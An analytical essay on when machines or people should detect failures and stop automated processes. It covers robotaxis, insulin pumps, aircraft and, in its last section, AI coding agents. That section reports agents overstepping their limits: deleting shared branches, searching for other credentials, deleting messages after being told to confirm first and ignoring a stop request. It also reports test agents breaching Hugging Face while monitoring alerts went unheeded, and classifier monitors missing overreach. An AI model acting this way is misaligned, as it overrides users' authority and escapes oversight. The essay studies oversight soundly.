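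In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that it had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Over the whole period, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they were recorded as unable to proceed without help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had causes other than dark traffic lights, such as ordinary congestion. The total counts stops, not cars, although SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

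The delays quickly spread to other people. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers that an undercount, but says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

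A small excess of requests for help can create a long wait. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 400 minutes of work an hour, which ten staff can handle with almost no wait because they have 600 minutes between them. If the cars ask twice an hour instead, the work rises to 800 minutes. The staff can answer only 1,200 of the 1,600 requests, so 400 are left over after an hour, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 20 minutes, which is long enough to block a street.

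This exposes a weakness in applying Chow's rule to one machine at a time. If an error is 20 times as bad as a quick handover, a car should stop when its probability of being right is below 95%. If a long queue makes each handover five times as bad, an error is only four times as bad as a handover, and the threshold drops to 75%. Cars should therefore continue at lower confidence as the queue grows, even though a longer queue doesn't make pedestrians any safer.

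It is better to reduce the cars' uncertainty so that fewer of them need to request confirmation. Waymo says it can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more evidence that a dark traffic light is due to the outage. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was newer, and admits that they needed adjusting for the fleet's current size.

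Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software did not appear to be at fault, according to Fortune (2025). On this view, the cars' requests for confirmation were reasonable, and Waymo should have been able to answer them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, similarly argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that operators need backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

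Both seem right, but spare staff are expensive if they have little to do on most days. A company that plans for the average number of requests implicitly assumes that its cars will get into difficulty independently, but a power cut puts hundreds of them in the same difficulty within minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders can't judge how much spare capacity it would need.

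### Pulling over with someone underneath

Waymo's cars caused trouble by waiting for permission to move. Two years earlier, in the same city, a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, had injured someone by moving without waiting for permission.

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and injured her severely, though she survived.

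The car pulled over as a safety measure. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that it was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a state such as being parked out of the way of traffic. The maneuver went wrong because the car had not detected the woman beneath it. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, an engineering consultancy's review found that the car also misjudged where she was, which part of it had hit her and its own position. These errors led it to continue when it should have made an emergency stop.

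Leaving the traffic lane would have been sensible after a minor scrape, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. The car had to identify the collision correctly to decide whether to move, and it misidentified it. A routine for reaching a safe state is least trustworthy when it depends on the same sensors and software that have just failed.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car could have waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move. This would probably have worked, because Cruise's remote assistance team seems to have known about the dragging almost at once. But the car would have had to detect that it might have hit a person, so it would be safer to require this wait after any collision that the car can't clearly identify as minor.

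That rule is the best defence of machine-detected stops in this case, because it would have kept the car halted. But it also makes more cars wait for an answer, which was the problem in San Francisco during the power cut. An earthquake could cause hundreds of minor collisions in a few minutes, and the rule would justifiably keep each car stopped in the road. Staying put is still the better default after a collision, because a traffic delay is usually much less serious than dragging someone along the road, and a company can reduce the delay by hiring more staff.

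### Processes that carry on

The loom, the pump, the robotaxi and the aircraft differ in how much work remains after the automation halts.

| Process | What still has to happen | Usual fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Weaving | Nothing, until someone repairs the thread | The loom stays stopped |
| Insulin delivery | The body still needs insulin | A preset background dose |
| Driving in a city | Other vehicles still need the road | The car stops in its lane or pulls over |
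| Flying at cruising altitude | Someone still has to fly the aircraft | The pilots fly by hand |

A loom can stand idle all weekend and its owner loses only some production, so even a rather oversensitive detector may be worth having. In Chow's terms, the cost of stopping is low and doesn't rise unexpectedly while the loom is idle.

Pausing insulin delivery can be safe, but only if something reliably restarts it before glucose rises too far. The MiniMed 670G had a function that stopped delivery up to 30 minutes before glucose was predicted to reach a preset low, and restarted it automatically once glucose had recovered.

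Whether a stopped car is safe depends on its surroundings. On a quiet street, a car that waits ten minutes at a junction mainly delays its passenger. If an ambulance is behind it, or several other cars have stopped at the same junction, the same wait can endanger someone else. Because the danger depends partly on how many cars stop together, testing a single car can't fully establish whether stopping is safe.

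An aircraft at cruising altitude can't stop. If it is stable, it may fly on for a while with little correction, which gives the pilots time to understand what has happened. But Flight 447 was close to the upper limit of its flight envelope when the autopilot disconnected, so there was little room for error. The safe state was a runway several hours away, and a pilot or the automation had to control the aircraft all the way there.

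### Which costs would remain after better design?

A machine that halted only when it had really reached a limit, and always told the operator exactly what was wrong, would cause no false alarms or unnecessary finger pricks, and people would have no reason to ignore or disable its warnings. Noisy measurements and badly chosen thresholds cause these problems, so designers can reduce them but probably not eliminate them.

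Most of the trouble in San Francisco also came from thresholds and planning. Many of the cars probably asked for confirmation of decisions they would have got right, since they handled thousands of dark junctions that day. Fewer would have asked if they had had better information about the power cut, and enough staff could have answered the rest promptly. The Cruise car had already halted, and the dragging came from its decision to move again. A better detector or a rule against moving again would have prevented it.

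On Flight 447, much of the fault was in the handover from the autopilot to the crew. A clear message about the speeds, flight directors that switched off, and more practice at altitude would each have improved the crew's chances. But the speed readings were wrong, so even an ideal detector would have had to report that the automation had reached its limit. A pilot would then have had to fly a large aircraft near the edge of its flight envelope, at night, without reliable speeds.

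When automation halts but the process it controls can't stop, a person has to take over, and that person may be slower, out of practice or busy with something else. Better thresholds make this happen less often, and a better handover makes the person's job easier. To avoid handing over at all, a simpler part of the automation has to keep the process stable, for example by delivering a preset dose of insulin or holding an aircraft's pitch and thrust steady.

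## How should one decide who detects and who stops?

People miss many silent failures, while machines raise false alarms and sometimes halt at a bad moment. A designer has to work out which errors would do less harm. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a method for deciding this based on expected value, the average result if the same situation came up many times.

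### Comparing expected losses

Suppose a detector, either a person or a machine, checks a process at regular intervals. At each check, p is the probability that the process has failed.

The method takes account of the benefits of correct decisions as well as the costs of wrong ones. The arithmetic is easier if the cost of a miss means how much worse it is to miss a failure than to catch it, and the cost of a false alarm means how much worse it is to raise one than to stay silent. Correct decisions then cost nothing, and

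expected loss = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The designer calculates this for each candidate and chooses the one with the lowest result. A failure that is detected but stopped too late should count as a miss, because the damage is much the same.

The following numbers are invented. The process has failed in one check out of 1,000, a miss costs 10,000 units and a false alarm costs 100. A person misses 50% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other checks. A machine misses 5% and raises a false alarm in 2%. The person's expected loss per check is

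0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.999 × 0.001 × 100 ≈ 5.1

and the machine's is

0.001 × 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.999 × 0.02 × 100 ≈ 2.5

The machine is the better detector here, although it raises 20 times as many false alarms as the operator. It remains better until its false alarm rate passes about 4.6%.

The choice also depends on how often the process fails. If it fails in fewer than about one check in 2,400, the person has the lower expected loss, because the machine's extra false alarms cause more loss than its extra catches prevent. But if the person missed 90% of failures because they were so rare, the machine would have the lower expected loss until failures were rarer than about one in 4,500 checks.

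### Is a person a useful second safeguard?

A designer can also use both detectors and let either stop the process. If their errors are independent, a failure gets through only when both miss it, which happens 2.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.05). A false alarm from either one also stops the process, so the false alarm rate rises slightly, to 2.1%. The expected loss is about 2.35. Adding the person halves the missed failures but cuts the total loss by only 6%, because most of the machine's loss comes from false alarms, which a second detector can't prevent.

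This assumes the person stays as attentive as before. If the alarm makes them relax and they miss 90% of failures instead of 50%, the loss rises to about 2.55, slightly more than with the machine alone. In this example, the person has to catch about a fifth of the failures the machine misses to offset the loss from their own false alarms.

A relaxed person might also raise fewer false alarms. If their false alarm rate fell to a fifth of what it was, as their detection rate did, the loss would be about 2.47 and the person would still help slightly. But a designer who counts on them to catch half of the machine's misses will greatly overestimate the protection they provide. The same is true if person and machine tend to miss the same failures.

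People are more useful checking the machine's alarms before anything stops than watching for the same failures as the machine. Suppose the person confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, and spends 10 units' worth of time on each alarm. The results for all the arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Failures missed | False stops | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50% | 0.1% | 5.10 |
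| Machine alone | 5% | 2% | 2.50 |
| Either can stop, attentive person | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.35 |
| Either can stop, relaxed person | 4.5% | 2.1% | 2.55 |
| Machine alerts, person decides | 14.5% | 0.1% | 1.76 |

The last arrangement has the lowest loss because the person prevents nearly all the false stops. But fewer than 5% of the alarms are real, and if the many false alarms lead the person to confirm less than about 82% of the real ones, letting the machine stop the process by itself would be better. The calculation also assumes that the process can safely continue while the person decides.

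The best sensitivity for the machine also depends on the person. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) modelled an operator and an alarm as two detectors that receive partly the same noisy information. It showed that the usual practice of setting the threshold that is best for the alarm alone does not give the best results for the pair.

Suppose the machine in the example has a less sensitive setting, with 12% misses and 1.4% false alarms. The machine alone does slightly worse at this setting, with a loss of 2.60 instead of 2.50. If an attentive person can also stop the process, the less sensitive setting is better (2.10 instead of 2.35), because the person catches half of the extra misses. If the person becomes less attentive, the original setting is better. A designer therefore needs to know how people behave once the alarm is in place.

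Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, measured how much people add to a machine detector. Eighteen students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags. A simulated detection system advised them, and they made the final decision. When the system gave a simple "danger" or "safe" message, the students and the system together distinguished dangerous bags from safe ones better than the system alone. Their advantage on the sensitivity measure was about 70% when the system was right 70% of the time, 41% when it was right 80% of the time, and 11% when it was right 90% of the time.

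When the alarm also gave two less confident messages, the students did worse than the 90% reliable system would have done alone. There were only six students at each level of reliability, so the exact percentages mean little. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the system, which may have made the human contribution look larger. The pattern still makes sense, because a better machine leaves a person fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change to wrong ones.

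### A take-off with two seconds to decide

Sometimes a person has hardly any time to confirm an alarm. If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilots must either stop or take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop below a speed called V1 and to continue at or above it. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

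According to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), if pilots are going to stop, they have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide, and start to slow down. At 75 metres per second, an aircraft covers 150 metres in two seconds.

Inagaki analysed this decision with a probability model. The sensor may give a false alert, and the pilots may misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. They may also hesitate because they can't tell whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the circumstances. By comparing the expected losses after an alert, he showed that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the authority to decide:

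- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate.
- Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

A simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why speed matters. Suppose nine alerts in ten are genuine and a needless stop does 1 unit of harm. A computer that obeys every alert below V1 makes a needless stop after one alert in ten. A pilot recognises half of the false alerts, which prevents an average of 0.05 units of harm per alert, but hesitates after 5% of the genuine ones.

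At low speed, a late stop might do only 0.1 units of harm, so hesitation adds an average of 0.0045 units per alert and the pilot is the better choice. Just below V1, a late stop might send the aircraft off the end of the runway. If that does 100 units of harm, hesitation adds an average of 4.5 units per alert, and the computer is the better choice even if a needless stop at that speed does ten times as much harm as before.

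Better displays could reduce the hesitation. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so pilots have to interpret it when they have the least time. Inagaki considers conventional warnings ineffective at reducing accidents from rejected take-offs. He suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead, and argued that pilots should keep authority at all times only if the display supports the decision directly. But when he, Takae and Moray tested this in 1999, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority moved between person and computer.

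People may also be unable to ask for help when they need it most. Inagaki cites Rouse's argument that somebody with enough time to instruct and supervise an automated aid could probably do the task without it. One answer is a system that gives the person the first chance to act. In some combat aircraft, a computer signals the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot doesn't pull up hard enough, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

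A computer with this authority can be wrong about when to use it. If operators feel they have to watch for such errors, they have one more automated system to supervise.

### Should the machine warn or act?

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, study the same choice in cars. Suppose the car ahead slows sharply and the driver does not brake. The driver's car can sound a warning or brake by itself. In either case it has to recognise that the situation is unsafe (with probability a) and that the driver isn't braking (with probability b). If the two judgements are independent, automatic braking prevents a crash with probability

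a × b

and a warning prevents it with probability

a × b × r

where r is the probability that the driver responds to the warning properly and in time. Since r is at most 1, a warning can never prevent more crashes than automatic braking. Both designs also react to nothing equally often, but the consequences differ. A needless warning may annoy the driver and reduce trust, while needless braking may cause the car behind to run into the back.

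The expected-loss method can be used to weigh these consequences numerically, although Inagaki and Sheridan don't do so. Suppose that in one situation out of 1,000 a crash is coming and the driver is doing nothing, and that the car detects 95% of these situations. In 2% of the other situations it reacts needlessly. The loss is 10,000 units for a crash, 100 for needless braking and 1 for a needless warning. Compared with a warning, automatic braking reduces the expected loss from crashes by 9.5 × (1 − r) units per situation, where r is the proportion of warnings that drivers respond to in time, but increases the expected loss from needless reactions by about 2 units. The car should therefore brake by itself if drivers respond in time to fewer than about 79% of warnings, and only warn them if they respond to more.

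Automatic braking can also wait longer than a warning, because it doesn't have to leave time for a person to react. The car can use the extra time to gather evidence, which reduces false reactions.

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming from behind. Her car could warn her, stiffen the steering wheel, or briefly ignore her steering. Ignoring her steering prevents the most collisions when the danger is real, but a false alarm would keep her from making a safe lane change. With a stiffer wheel she can still change lanes, but she may do so even when the danger is real.

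Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to let the car block their lane changes, although blocking was better than warnings at preventing accidents. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but dislike one that stops them doing what they want. The simulated car never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so drivers might well object more to a real one.

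### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

All these calculations need numbers that designers often don't have. Catching 60 out of 60 test failures doesn't rule out a 5% miss rate, because a machine that misses 5% of failures would get that score about one time in 20. If the process fails in one check out of 1,000, it would take about 60,000 checks to collect 60 natural failures. Engineers can cause failures deliberately, but only the kinds they have thought of.

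The numbers for human operators are even less certain, because they change with workload, experience and the machine's track record. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt models of operators on the basis of twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. Even Sheridan later doubted whether dividing functions between people and automation could become a science, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

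But designers don't always need exact numbers. In the first example, the machine is the better choice whether failures occur in one check out of 100 or one out of 1,000. If the plausible range is from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the better choice depends on where in that range the true rate falls, so it is worth finding out how common failures are. Even a designer who estimates nothing has to choose a detector and a threshold, and that choice implies some view of the probabilities and consequences.

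Another difficulty is that many problems are a matter of degree. A machine part may be slightly worn, or two aircraft a little too close together. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) give both the problem and the response a value between "absent" and "present". A weak response to a moderate problem can then count partly as a hit and partly as a miss. This makes the rates more realistic, but somebody has to decide how serious each problem is.

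A single figure for loss can also hide a conflict between goals. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant. The procedure took the least time on average when the automation gave operators a limited time to veto each action, but it put the least mental load on them when the automation acted first and informed them afterwards. Goodrich and Boer (2000), in *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, similarly argue that a decision to assist or replace an operator has several attributes, including the operator's capabilities and preferences. These attributes can be combined into one expected loss only after someone has decided, for example, how much extra mental load to accept in order to save a minute.

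### Who pays for each error?

The formula adds up costs without regard to who bears them. Suppose the company that chooses the detector in the first example pays only a tenth of the cost of a miss, or 1,000 units, and other people bear the rest. Its expected loss is then about 0.6 with the person and 2.05 with the machine. The company would save money by choosing the person, although society would lose about twice as much as with the machine.

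Uber's one-second delay raises the same problem. It reduced needless emergency manoeuvres, which benefited the company and anyone in the car, but pedestrians bore part of the risk. In San Francisco, a cautious stop might have protected a robotaxi's passengers while delaying an ambulance for someone else. So a company may choose too few stops or too many, depending on which harms it can ignore.

Making companies pay for harm to others would bring their calculations closer to society's. But it would still leave open whether it is fair to put one group at risk for another group's convenience. An alternative is to set a maximum miss rate for the people most at risk and compare expected losses only among designs that meet it. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss decision criteria other than expected value.

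### Responsibility without a chance to act

The law may hold the operator responsible even if the machine is better at detecting the problem. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* describes a talk in which Pritchett criticised a mismatch in US aviation rules, under which pilots can delegate authority to automation but remain legally responsible however much of the flying it does.

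This is reasonable when the operator chose to use the automation, could see what it was doing, and had time to stop it. It is much less reasonable when a car stops turning in the middle of a bend and leaves its lane about a second later, because making the driver responsible for stopping the automation doesn't give her time to do it. According to the FAA design standard, operators need to be actively involved to exercise their responsibilities, and a supervisor of highly reliable automation may have very little involvement.

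The objection also applies to letting the machine act, which can leave people answerable for something they didn't control. The Convention on Road Traffic, in the version that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Read strictly, this would rule out automatic braking, even when it would prevent a crash that the driver could not. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore reject the idea that the human must always have the final authority. They also think it unwise to blame operators who had almost no time to respond, merely because they formally had full authority.

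Several people can share responsibility. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes rules, developed by a group led by Miller, under which the people who design, develop and deploy a computer system share responsibility for it. Under this approach, an engineer who sets a warning threshold would share responsibility for a warning that comes too late, and so would a manager who assigns one operator more machines than anyone could watch.

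When responsibility is shared, each party may blame the others. Sharing works better if the designer records in advance who should detect each foreseeable failure, who should stop it, and how much time they will have. If a failure leaves two seconds to respond and many operators need five, the designer should assign the stop to the machine and record that the people who built and approved it are answerable for whether it works.

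## Who stops an AI agent that exceeds its task?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses its own actions to pursue a goal that a person has set. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it has finished or needs input from a person. This arrangement is supervisory control in Sheridan's strict sense. For example, someone might ask an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. If the expenses system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the company's policy.

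An agent can exceed its limits while working competently, unlike the lane-keeping system in the earlier examples, which reached its limits when it could no longer do its job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. In both cases, the limit was set by what the user meant and had the right to authorise, not by what the agent was able to do.

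Ordinary software can check only written limits, like the purchasing program with its spending cap. A language model can also infer unwritten limits from context, but it may infer them wrongly. Some limits apply only to combinations of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent may have permission to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to an outsider. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes from lack of skill, but that alone doesn't keep them within their authority, and a more capable agent can do more if it exceeds that authority.

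### How often does anyone stop the agent?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, and with agents that customers had built on its models. Claude classified the records because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting them. The study divides Claude Code's work into turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

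Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5% among users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic thinks new users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The approval settings may explain part of the rise in interruptions, since someone who approves every action can presumably refuse one without interrupting. But they probably don't explain all of it. If each setting had a constant interruption rate, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and 1% without it to produce the totals, which is a very wide gap. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks.

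The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Nobody knows how many of those turns contained something worth stopping, so it's unclear whether users interrupt too rarely. In the experiments on silent failures, researchers could count the misses because they had planted the failures themselves, but Anthropic's records don't include problems that neither the user nor Claude caught.

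Claude also stops itself to ask for clarification, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, Claude asks a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while humans interrupt in 7.1%.

Most of these stops had little to do with exceeded limits. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. People interrupted Claude mainly to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

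Anthropic sells the product it is reporting on, and it uses the results to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. To its credit, it acknowledges many of the study's weaknesses, including that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Do people read what they approve?

When Anthropic did this study, Claude Code by default asked for approval before running commands or changing files. This is management by consent, the approach the airline pilots preferred.

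Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Since people tend to overrate their own diligence, they probably check requests less carefully than they reported.

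Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. To test reviewers directly, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

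The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have cared less than usual. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them care more. Either way, 13.6% is far below the half of volunteers who caught the single failure in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment.

An independent experiment found much better detection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

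The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference. Yan's participants read plain descriptions and made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 harmless ones. The results also depend on what counts as a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people who had to approve or block each action let Yan's assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68% of the overreach.

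Setting rules in advance didn't help. Another group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, and had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, which slightly weakens the comparison with the others.

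Real prompts often give people less information than Yan's descriptions did. Most show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment had similar trouble predicting what their approval would trigger.

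Asking for approval more often can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as limited. A reviewer may read every request when there are only five, but approve a malicious action without checking it when it follows three hundred harmless ones. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this. Sending fewer requests helps only if something other than the reviewer correctly selects the actions that need review.

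### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic gave the same dangerous commands to its auto mode, in which a separate model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
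|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped the command, together they would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check was most needed. In the earlier invented example, catching 5% of the missed commands would not make up for the person's own false alarms.

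These are the company's figures for its own product, and the commands were clearly dangerous. An earlier, harder test by Anthropic used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. A better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this, because the error is about what the user meant. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

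Detecting overreach doesn't help much if the user then approves it. In a third version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed every action and passed the doubtful ones to the user. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, but users approved 46% of them anyway. Claude Code's classifier blocks the action, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. Its advantage over people may therefore come partly from being able to block actions, although the overreach in Yan's experiment was also much milder than a dangerous command.

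In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from a later version onward. Users in the February study had to choose automatic approval themselves, so its figures may be a poor guide to people who start with a machine reviewer and never learn what the prompts were for.

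### Does the agent ask when it should?

When an agent pauses to ask for clarification, the machine has detected the need to stop. It can err by asking about something the user has already made clear, or by carrying on when it should have asked. Counting how often an agent asks, as Anthropic's study does, measures neither error. Suppose 10% of turns need a question. An agent that asks in 16.4% of turns might ask in all of those and add a few unnecessary questions, while one that asks just as often but at random would miss about 84% of the turns that needed a question.

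Anthropic says it trains Claude by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than assume. It also says there is no rigorous standard test of how reliably agents reveal uncertainty, and that nobody independently verifies the tests companies run on their own systems. Abstention benchmarks, which test whether a model recognizes unanswerable questions, are only a rough guide because an agent also has to judge whether it is allowed to do something.

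Agents don't always ask permission before acting. One agent in Anthropic's log hit a login error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials without asking. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. These anecdotes can't show how common the problem is, but the second shows that telling an agent to ask first doesn't force it to do so.

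How often an agent should ask also depends on whether anyone is there to answer. A question that a developer might answer in half a minute at three in the afternoon can hold up the work until morning if the agent asks it at eleven at night. By Chow's rule, the agent should therefore act on less certainty overnight. That is hard to accept when nobody is watching, so it would be better to leave the agent only tasks whose results someone can undo.

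### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, so the case isn't typical of agents in ordinary use, but it is unusually well documented. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

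| Date | What people or monitoring noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during a test. | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test didn't have to stop. |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal service. | Staff took the service offline. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 8 July | OpenAI did not detect that agents had reached the public internet. | The agents carried on. |
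| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. | Staff began to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face. | It informed Hugging Face and began containment. |

OpenAI started to contain the agents 12 days after they reached the internet and 23 days after the alert about the earlier episode. Hugging Face, the target of the attack, was faster and stopped it before OpenAI knew it had happened. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack by the time it disclosed it, although it didn't know who was responsible.

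Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Missing a sign and failing to act on it are different failures. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and staff read its alert and correctly traced it to a test. In Dekker and Woods's terms, they saw an anomaly and decided that it wasn't an exception. Whether this was a poor decision at the time depends on how many similar alerts had been harmless. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't grasped the significance of the messages the agents were sending each other.

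OpenAI also says that the guardrails in its products would have recognized the incident as unsafe. That may well be true, but the June alert shows that detection isn't enough if a person can then let the work continue.

### Which earlier findings carry over?

The findings on attention seem to apply best to AI agents. Anthropic's testers, like Mackworth's volunteers, missed more as the session went on. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which people rarely noticed that an attacker was using a compromised agent to deceive them. Another study it cites found that supervising an agent as it operated on-screen interfaces helped people avoid manipulative designs but narrowed their attention.

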